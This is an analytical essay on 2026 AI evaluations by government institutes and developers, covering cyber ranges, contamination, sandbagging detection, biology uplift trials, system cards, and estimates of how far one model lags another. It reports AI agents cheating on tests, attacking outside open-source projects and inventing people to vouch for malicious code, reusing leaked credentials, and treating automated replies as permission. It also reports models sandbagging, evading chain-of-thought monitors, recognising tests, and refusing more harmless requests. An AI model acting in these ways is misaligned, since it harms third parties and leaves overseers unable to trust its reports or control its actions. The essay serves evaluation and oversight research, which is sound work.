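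AISI's July 2026 finding that cheating occurred in all of its cyber capability evaluations doesn't show how often it occurred in each one. An evaluation would be counted whether one in a thousand successes was dishonest or five hundred were. To correct a particular score, a reader needs to know what share of the successful attempts involved cheating and whether the evaluators removed those attempts before calculating the score.

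A model can stray far from its task, as shown by the unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations that AISI disclosed in 2026. On 28 July, a week after the cheating report, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The transfers came from a hacking challenge that AISI had run 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken such actions in 10 of those runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The security team found the behaviour by watching network traffic, not through the scoring of the test.

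Evaluators now use several methods against cheating. They cut off the model's internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy. They also read transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. AISI has released tools, such as Transect, that help reviewers find suspicious parts of long transcripts. After the July incident, AISI also began monitoring evaluations as they run. These methods work best when the model does something obviously odd, such as opening a file called "solution". Reviewers may miss a shortcut that looks like ordinary hacking.

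Zero Energy makes the problem harder because it has no official solution to compare the runs with. In an ordinary capture-the-flag task, a model that ignores the planted weakness and gets the flag anyway is suspect. In Zero Energy, the designers hadn't planned any of the successful routes, including the one through the misconfigured router. Counting those runs as successes is reasonable, since the router was part of the simulated network and real companies also misconfigure their routers. Attacking the software that runs the simulation would have been cheating.

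### Tasks seen in training

A model's score can also be too high because the test's answers were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where hackers often publish their solutions to well-known challenges. A model trained on a solution may repeat it without being able to solve a new challenge of the same difficulty.

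Evaluators usually use held-out tests, whose tasks they keep private so that the answers don't reach a model's training data. Zero Energy is a strong example because the models solved it the first time AISI used it, so their training data could not have included a record of an earlier attempt. It also had no planted route for anyone to write about. Evaluators can also build tests from events too recent to be in the training data, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra with 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests whether models can find unreported flaws in real products, for which there should be no published answers.

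Private tests lose some of their value with use. When a model runs on the developer's computers, the test tasks pass through those computers, and evaluators have to rely on the developer not to train on them. Developers may also train models on exercises that resemble the test without copying it, which keeping the test private doesn't prevent. A model trained this way does have the skill, but perhaps only for networks built in the same style as the exercises. Testing on real software helps, as does testing on ranges by several independent designers. The Astra models improved on both Zero Energy and FrontierCyber, which makes it less likely that either score comes from narrow practice.

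### Models that recognise a test

Models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a sealed environment) on its research platform. AISI had tried to hide where the agent was, but the agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

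A model's ability to detect that it is being tested is a bigger problem for propensity evaluations than for capability evaluations. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it does elsewhere. In a capability test, the evaluators have told the model to do its best, and a successful attack demonstrates the skill even if the model detected that the network was fake. The Astra models could probably have worked out that Zero Energy was an exercise, since the company had no real users, but their success still demonstrates the skill. Their willingness to attack in the range, however, is poor evidence about whether they would attack a real company when asked.

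Evaluators try to make tests more realistic and remove clues such as file names and user accounts that identify the institute. They also search transcripts for mentions of being tested, but this misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing about it. Removing clues also has limits, as the OpenClaw experiment showed.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would make a dangerous model look safe. Developers could train a model to fail certain tests, and some researchers worry that a model could come to do so on its own, for instance because a high score would lead to restrictions on it.

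AISI has tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In the experiment, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform in certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Methods based only on the models' answers failed against a model that convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods based on the models' internal workings did better but were also unreliable.

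The second team recovered the hidden ability by training the sandbagging models further on correct solutions. Even a single example restored their full performance. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterward didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter much to a government institute, which mainly needs to know how capable the model is and can report the higher score. But an outside tester can train the model only if the developer allows it, and the tester may not have correct solutions for the hardest tasks.

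Sandbagging can't explain the Astra models' success at Zero Energy. It could in principle explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failure, but nothing AISI has reported suggests that it does. Limited ability or too small a budget is a more ordinary explanation.

### Chemistry and biology

To test hacking skills, evaluators can build a realistic target and let the model attack it. They can't do the same for biological weapons, because no responsible institute would ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. Instead, evaluators test parts of the process. They ask models questions about laboratory work, have people write plans with a model's help, or have people do harmless experiments that need similar skills. They want to measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the internet and other ordinary sources.

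AISI has published less on this subject than on hacking. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, stated that AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, compared with using the internet alone. This is stronger evidence than a quiz score that models help people plan, because it compares people with and without a model. But even if an expert considers a plan feasible, carrying it out depends on laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination and noticing early that an experiment is going wrong.

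*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested that next step in the summer of 2025. Researchers divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. Both groups worked in a physical laboratory on tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic code.

Only about four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the whole process. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even that was not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people worse, to 2.62.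 People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

The trial is good evidence that access to the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists in one summer. It's also a reason not to treat a model's success on written tests, or even on planning, as a measure of what its users can do in a laboratory. But it doesn't rule out that the models helped. So few people in either group finished the process that a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the completion rate.

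The trial also left out the people who might worry a security agency most, trained biologists who lack a particular piece of expertise. They might benefit more than novices, or less. The participants used models that were a generation or more old when the results appeared. Because the trial's main result is a kind of failure, better models, more practice at using them or more time in the laboratory could all change the outcome.

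AISI's most recent biology posts, from October 2026, are about controlling access to tools. One study examined protein models, which are AI systems trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. The developers of these models had left sensitive data out of the training. AISI found that this was effective at removing the dangerous abilities while leaving others intact, but that further training might restore the dangerous ones. Another study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the originals is less useful. These studies help governments decide which controls are worth having, but neither measured whether a person with one of these tools could make anything dangerous.

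## How a government report differs from a developer's system card

AISI's posts on GPT-6 Astra cover hacking and one kind of unprompted behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, also covers biology, health advice, deception, teenage users and much else. The table compares it with AISI's recent reports.

| | OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra | AISI's reports |
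|---|---|---|
| Author | The company that sells the model | A state research body |
| Choice of tests | OpenAI, which also invites outside testers | AISI, as far as its access allows |
| Access | Training data, checkpoints from throughout training, records of staff use | The versions and settings that the developer supplies |
| Risks covered | Dozens of topics, for one company's models | Usually one domain, often for several companies' models |
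| Thresholds | OpenAI's own levels, such as High and Critical | No pass mark; AISI compares models with each other and with human experts |
| Safeguards | Some tests with them on, some with them off | Usually off in capability tests |
| Corrections | A dated change log at the top | Later posts and papers |
| Decision served | Whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards | What governments and defenders should prepare for |

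### What the card contains

The card opens with a seven-point overview, followed by tests of everyday harms such as poor answers to people in distress. It then covers *alignment*, or whether the model keeps to what its users and developer intend, and *monitorability*, or how well a person or program can spot misbehaviour by watching the model work. The last part applies the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for sorting dangerous abilities into levels and setting safeguards for each. OpenAI knows what it trained Astra on, but it tells readers little more than that the data were diverse and filtered.

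OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The company can't test that directly, so it asks the model questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong and compares the score with a threshold based on human experts.

| Test (number of questions) | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
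|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322) | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols (108) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60) | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished protocols (156) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The third column matters because Astra refuses many of these questions. On the 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, its score amounts to 38 correct answers, and it refused or sidestepped another 16. OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, which took Astra past the threshold and raised the number of tests it passes from two to three out of four. This adjustment makes the model look more dangerous than the raw score does, so OpenAI does not seem to be flattering itself here.

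The thresholds for Critical are more open to question. They concern help to experts in developing a new threat, and there is no group of people who do this well to compare a model with. OpenAI used four prediction tests and set the thresholds after internal discussion, using a survey of 14 outside experts to inform three of them. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, Astra scored 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI admits that setting the number was difficult. An outsider can't easily tell whether 0.60 is the right threshold, and OpenAI's decision about stronger biological safeguards depends partly on it.

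To assess hacking, OpenAI relied heavily on its own experts, who watched Astra attack real software in a laboratory and weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke through a browser's defences after 29 hours, but that copy lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through the defences of an operating system. OpenAI concluded from this and other evidence that Astra was Critical. It withheld the names of the products because many copies may still be unpatched, so readers can't judge how hard the targets were. Irregular, which tested Astra for the card, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

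A developer has incentives to set such a rating too low or too high. A Critical rating means costly safeguards and a slower release, but it also advertises the product to anyone who wants a model for security work. AISI's Zero Energy result, which came three months later, was useful partly because AISI had neither incentive.

### Retired tests and corrections

OpenAI dropped two hacking tests that it had used to decide whether to rate models High, because recent models had scored near the maximum. It replaced a third with newer tests and expert assessments. It also retired two biology tests after reporting their results one last time.

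One of those biology tests asked the model which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI hadn't told the models that exactly one would. Its staff found from the transcripts that some unfinished versions of the model had worked this out from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". Astra itself scored zero, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Without the transcripts, OpenAI might have kept using a flawed test, and few outsiders see transcripts from unfinished versions.

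Replacing an outdated test is good practice, and AISI did much the same when it moved from The Last Ones to Zero Energy. But readers then can't track a score from one card to the next. OpenAI warns that even tests with the same name may not be comparable across cards, because it changes graders, data and software. Between the Sol and Astra cards, it changed the scoring method and software for one hacking benchmark, which raised scores slightly.

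The choice of tests also affects how much progress a card shows. OpenAI built its main set of safety conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model will tend to do better on this set, even if it makes as many mistakes elsewhere, because the cases were chosen for the old models' mistakes. OpenAI says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, and the same caution applies to the size of the improvement.

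The change log had six entries by 29 September. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", so people who read the card on the day of release, including most journalists, saw the results without it. OpenAI also removed a chart that it thought confusing. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had misconfigured the test. The log doesn't include the old scores, so only someone with a saved copy of the earlier card can see how large the error was.

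AISI's corrections can be harder to find. For example, the second checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was disclosed only in the June research paper.

### Outside tests inside the card

OpenAI also summarises tests by other organisations. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it thought should be refused, up from 66.2% for Sol. They also refused about 5% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

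Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way. To its credit, OpenAI published that conclusion.

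AISI contributed two sets of results. One concerned monitorability. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's monitoring software reads this *chain of thought* for signs of trouble. The software has less to read if a model can solve hard problems without writing anything down, or can control what it writes. AISI found that Astra could do both far better than Sol:

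- Without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.
- When told to follow a rule about how to write its reasoning, Astra did so 93% of the time and Sol 48%.

AISI ran out of time to test Astra's monitorability as an agent, and it made no claim about whether the model evades monitors in practice. OpenAI tested this and found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. The two organisations used different tests and reached similar conclusions, which makes this one of the better supported findings in the card. AISI's index of posts up to late October lists no separate report on its results, so readers had to find them in OpenAI's system card for the model.

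They also had to read a long way into it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version for launch day, mentions the decline in monitorability but not AISI's other result, that Astra had attacked software suppliers in simulations. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes the launch announcement for the same omission. Transformer reported that OpenAI described Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

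### The supply-chain simulations

AISI designed this test after models had carried out supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects. It gave Astra very difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model also got a summary of earlier failed attempts. Other language models produced the response to every command, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI wanted to see whether the model would keep to the challenge or attack outside software to get around it.

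In the card, OpenAI reports that Astra went outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. A sample is one run of the simulation, not a separate challenge. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 in 500.

AISI published its own post on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* reports the post's rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

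The 12% and 29.2% figures can't come from the same runs counted in the same way. No whole number of successes out of 499 runs gives 29.2%, since 145 would be 29.1% and 146 would be 29.3%. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% interval for 60 successes in 499 runs is about 9% to 15%, if the runs are independent.

The definitions seem to make the gap harder to explain. The figure in the card appears to count a range of malicious actions, while the later one counts only completed supply-chain attacks, which ought to be rarer. AISI must have changed something else, perhaps the mix of scenarios, the model version, the reasoning setting or the scoring. It was already running follow-up experiments when the card came out, and the later figure may come from those. OpenAI's summary and Help Net Security's account don't explain the difference, so readers shouldn't take the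 gap as a sign that Astra's behaviour got worse during September.

The comparison between models in AISI's post is more informative, assuming that AISI tested all three under the same conditions. Astra completed an attack more than four times as often as Sol. Part of that difference could be skill, because a less capable model might try just as often and fail. But AISI also found a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in Astra, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

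OpenAI's tests rank Sol and Astra in the opposite order. In the most similar test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a second, easier target, which was forbidden, in the software that ran the test. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

Both results can be true, because OpenAI's forbidden target belonged to the test equipment, while AISI's targets were outside projects on what looked like the open internet. A model could have learned to leave test equipment alone but not other people's software. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument. It points out that Astra's failure rate fell to zero on some tests but only by a factor of two or three in more realistic office work, and suggests that OpenAI trained away particular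 failures without fixing their cause.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* makes a plausible argument but overstates it. The post claims that minor misbehaviour in simulated coding work was almost exactly as common in Astra as in Sol, but OpenAI's figures are 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. OpenAI also says that it built several of the tests after training had finished and didn't train on copies of the planted-target test. Some of the zeros may have a more mundane explanation. OpenAI repeatedly revised one test until it brought out bad behaviour, and if it was watching Sol during those revisions, the test would exaggerate the difference between the models.

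AISI's post also reports, in Astra's favour, that it often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. According to the card, Astra asked 81% of the time and sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

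The phrase "despite being told not to" in Help Net Security's headline fits the runs in which AISI had ruled out using the internet. Attacks were rare in those runs, at 0.4% according to the card. Clear instructions therefore made a large difference, which is useful to anyone deploying the model, but they didn't eliminate the behaviour. A company that runs an agent a million times would care about a 0.4% rate.

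The biggest uncertainty is whether Astra believed the environment was real. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can get hurt, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. AISI cited earlier real incidents as a reason not to rely on Astra judging this correctly, because models from other companies had wrongly concluded that parts of the environment were simulated.

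Someone who read only the card couldn't have known that Astra did worse than Sol on AISI's test, because the card gives no figures for earlier models. AISI may not have had those figures by 3 September. OpenAI updated the card on 29 September, the day after AISI's post, to add an appendix about a new product. The change log up to that date doesn't mention AISI's comparison.

### The July incident, as AISI and OpenAI told it

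On 4 August 2026 AISI and OpenAI each published an account of the July incident in AISI's hacking tests.

AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The result is usually summarised as 19 actions in 122 runs, which isn't a rate because one run could include several actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs.

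Even these percentages are unreliable, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public project, which included inventing people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left.

AISI listed its own errors at some length. It had given the agents open internet access, having accepted that risk with earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. But AISI didn't attribute all the misbehavior to these errors, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge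 properly.

OpenAI (2026) covered only the two actions by its own model, Sol, and attributed the others to "models from another lab". It gave details of those two actions that AISI's post left out. Sol had reused a credential that the other company's agent had left in public, and it had opened accounts with outside services. It had also tried and failed to make a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. OpenAI added that the instructions had named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but hadn't specified how the agents could use the internet.

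The two accounts agree on the facts, but their agreement is weak confirmation because OpenAI learned what happened from AISI. AISI told the company on 3 August, six days after discovering the behaviour and a day before both accounts appeared. The accounts differ in emphasis. OpenAI presented the incident mainly as a problem with outside testing and announced a review of how it works with testers. AISI accepted much of that but also called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

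OpenAI and AISI each had an interest in their own version of events. OpenAI's account presents its model as a minor participant in somebody else's accident, which is roughly consistent with the numbers. AISI's account makes the institute look candid, and uses an embarrassment to justify the institute's existence by arguing that "this is precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". AISI said it would work with METR on an independent review, which is the right remedy because an institute investigating itself has the same conflict of interest as a company writing its own system card. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered AISI's disclosure and another tester's on the same day, which made it harder to treat the incident as one laboratory's bad luck.

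### What each author is able to know

The best argument for the system card is that only the developer could have written most of it. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models and had both Astra and Sol redo the last step. Its monitoring software flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a safeguard to get a job done or reading messages with a password that the user hadn't offered. Such events are so rare that a small set of invented scenarios would probably miss them, and an outside institute doesn't have OpenAI's tasks.

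A developer also knows what data the model was trained on. Astra got full marks on one hacking benchmark, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built its set of recently disclosed flaws to avoid this kind of recall.

OpenAI also reports some findings that go against its interest, which makes them more believable. The company told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such sandbagging reliably.

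The obvious argument for a government report is that AISI has no product to sell and no launch date to meet. It can also run rival companies' models on the same test. OpenAI compares Astra mainly with its own earlier models, so readers learn that Astra is safer than those models but not whether it is safer than a competitor's. When AISI looked for cheating in hacking tests, it found that every model it checked had tried to cheat, which no single developer could have reported from its own system card.

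Governments may also know things that companies don't. An intelligence agency can have information about which groups are trying to use AI for attacks and what is holding them back. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, drew on such knowledge when it interpreted the Zero Energy result. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the institutes with expertise in national security as well as in machine learning and measurement. But the public can't check secret knowledge, so it has to trust the resulting judgement, much as it has to trust a company's.

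### How independent the government institutes are

AISI and the American centre test unreleased models only because developers let them. In 2025 the American centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. In a post about the partnership, OpenAI reported that the centre later found two unknown flaws in the released version and built an attack that worked about half the time. The developer controls how long the testers get, which version they see and how much of the model's reasoning is visible. On long hacking runs with Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that AISI expected were missing.

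AISI's September post compared OpenAI's new flagship unfavorably with its predecessors less than four weeks after launch, and AISI was still testing OpenAI's models in November. This is evidence that an institute will not always avoid embarrassing a company that could refuse it access next time. The risk of losing access could still lead an institute to soften its wording or leave a finding for the developer to report, which would be much harder for an outsider to detect.

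The institutes and the companies also share methods, and sometimes contractors. Irregular worked with AISI on token budgets and tested Astra for OpenAI. In July, a mistake in one of Irregular's test environments gave OpenAI's models internet access, and the same environment led to incidents with other companies' models. AISI said the permissive settings behind its own incident had been common practice in the field. Agreement between organisations is weaker evidence than it looks when they all make the same assumption. For instance, AISI and OpenAI both used language models to simulate Astra's surroundings when they tested its behaviour, so a model that can detect a simulation could mislead both.

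Political interest is harder to document, and it affects the two countries differently. In the week of Astra's launch, two parts of the US government gave opposite verdicts on Anthropic, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios that "we trust Anthropic", because the company had done what the government asked. Two days later, Emil Michael of the Pentagon said the company was still a "supply chain risk", a label it had received after refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Neither official mentioned a test of Anthropic's models in the remarks quoted.

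NIST belongs to Lutnick's department, so the Americans who test Anthropic's models work for a man who has publicly said that the company is "back on the right side". AISI is also part of a government department, but no British minister has made a comparable statement that might cast doubt on its published results for American models. None of this shows that anyone has altered a score. Such pressure would more easily affect which models an institute tests and which results it announces, and the public doesn't see those choices being made.

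## How governments estimate that one model is months behind another

In May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the frontier. People remember a figure in months more easily than a table of scores, and they use it in arguments about policy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and says nobody had a clear answer.

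Evaluators have to infer a lag from test results. CAISI tested many models, reduced each model's results to one ability score, and looked for when American models had reached the score that DeepSeek's model has now. The choice of tests and the definition of the frontier can each change the estimate by months.

### The nine tests

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. The last row of the table gives the ability scores that CAISI calculated.

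| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
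| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Ability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Two of these, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, are held-out tests. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used the ARC Prize Foundation's "semi-private" set of tasks, which a few third parties may have seen. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of them and estimated the 32% with its statistical model.

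Most of V4 Pro's deficit against Opus 4.6 comes from three of the nine tests. It was 14 to 17 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but one point behind on GPQA-Diamond and slightly ahead on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests.

CAISI says it committed to its test suite in advance. Otherwise, an evaluator could run dozens of benchmarks and publish only the ones where a rival does badly. Outsiders can't check this commitment because CAISI pointed to no dated public list. Five of the nine tests were also in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, but the three with the large gaps were newer. One innocent explanation is that the best models were close to full marks on the older mathematics tests, so CAISI needed harder ones.

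### One ability score from many tests

Averages mislead when models have taken different tests, although they would be simpler to use. A model that scored 90% on an easy test isn't necessarily better than one that scored 50% on a hard test. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that simple averages can fail substantially when many results are missing and tasks vary in difficulty. CAISI's comparison over time covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and not every model had taken every test.

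CAISI instead used a method based on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. The models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. A common version of the formula is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(correct) is the probability that a given model solves a given task, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The symbol a stands for the task's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model one unit below it succeeds 27%. With a = 2, the figures are 88% and 12%.

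*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes this as a two-parameter form, because each task has both a difficulty and a discrimination. CAISI used the simpler one-parameter version, known as 1PL, in which a is 1 for every task and only the difficulty varies. (CAISI writes δ instead of b.)

A computer fits the statistical model by searching for the values for each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty that best predict which models solved which tasks. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine benchmarks, so it probably counted about three times as much as any one mathematics test.

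The abilities have no natural zero, so CAISI converted them to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. On this scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicted results well. Each task has results from at most 35 models, which isn't many for estimating a second property of the task. The drawback is that a badly written task counts as much as a good one. A single ability score also hides differences between subjects. By CAISI's estimate, Opus 4.6 has about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task, yet V4 Pro did slightly better in mathematics.

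Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the data the method was made for. An exam board may have thousands of students who prepared separately, while CAISI had 35 models, several of them from the same companies, and models from the same company may well get the same questions wrong. But the alternatives have problems too. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, argue that explicit statistical models make benchmark results more accurate and reliable.

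### From ability to months

An invented example shows how a gap in ability becomes a gap in time. Suppose that frontier ability rises by 1.0 unit a year and stands at 3.0 today, and that a new model has an ability of 2.4. The frontier was at 2.4 about 0.6 years ago, so the new model lags by 7.2 months. In general:

lag in months = 12 × (frontier ability − model's ability) ÷ frontier's rise per year

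If the estimate of θ is wrong by 0.2, the lag changes by 12 × 0.2 ÷ 1.0 = 2.4 months, so the true figure could be 4.8 or 9.6 months instead of 7.2. If the frontier rises by 1.5 units a year instead of 1.0, the same gap of 0.6 equals a lag of only 4.8 months.

The frontier in CAISI's data moves faster than in this example. CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points, or about 2.6 units of θ, in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, equals only about two weeks. But the margin doesn't account for how a different set of tests might have changed the result.

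A rough calculation shows how large that effect could be. Without CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and with the three remaining domains weighted equally, V4 Pro averages 84% and Opus 4.6 averages 85%. The one-parameter model would give them nearly the same ability, putting V4 Pro about level with a model Anthropic had released less than three months earlier.

CAISI was not necessarily wrong to include those three tests. When several models score above 90% on a test, the test can do little to separate them. Under the formula, a result on a task that a model has a 97% chance of solving carries about a ninth as much information about its ability as a result on a task with a 50% chance. The estimate therefore has to depend mostly on hard tests, and disputes about the lag are largely about whether those tests are good.

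The estimated lag also depends on how the frontier is drawn, so the same gap in points can translate to four, seven or eight and a half months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes its own capability index, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. It compares those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

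These figures differ because the frontier rises in jumps. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. A lag of either eight or five months is defensible, and the uncertainty in Kimi K2.6's score is wide enough to include both models' scores.

CAISI gave its fullest account of its frontier line in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026). A model counts as frontier if its estimated ability is higher than that of every earlier model from the same country. CAISI fits a straight line through those models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, the first to reason at length before answering. Starting earlier would probably have made the line flatter, because progress was slower then. On a flatter line, the same gap in ability corresponds to more months.

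Evaluators also have to decide whether to count models that the public can't use. CAISI's May chart covered only publicly released models, but its July tests included Claude Mythos Preview. If an open-weight model eventually matches Mythos Preview, the measured lag will be longer if evaluators count from April 2026 than if they count from the date a similar model went on general sale.

### Where DeepSeek's own results differ

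According to CAISI, DeepSeek's data made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek itself claimed less, writing in its technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that the model falls "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates therefore differ by two to five months, not six. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats DeepSeek's admission as broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead.

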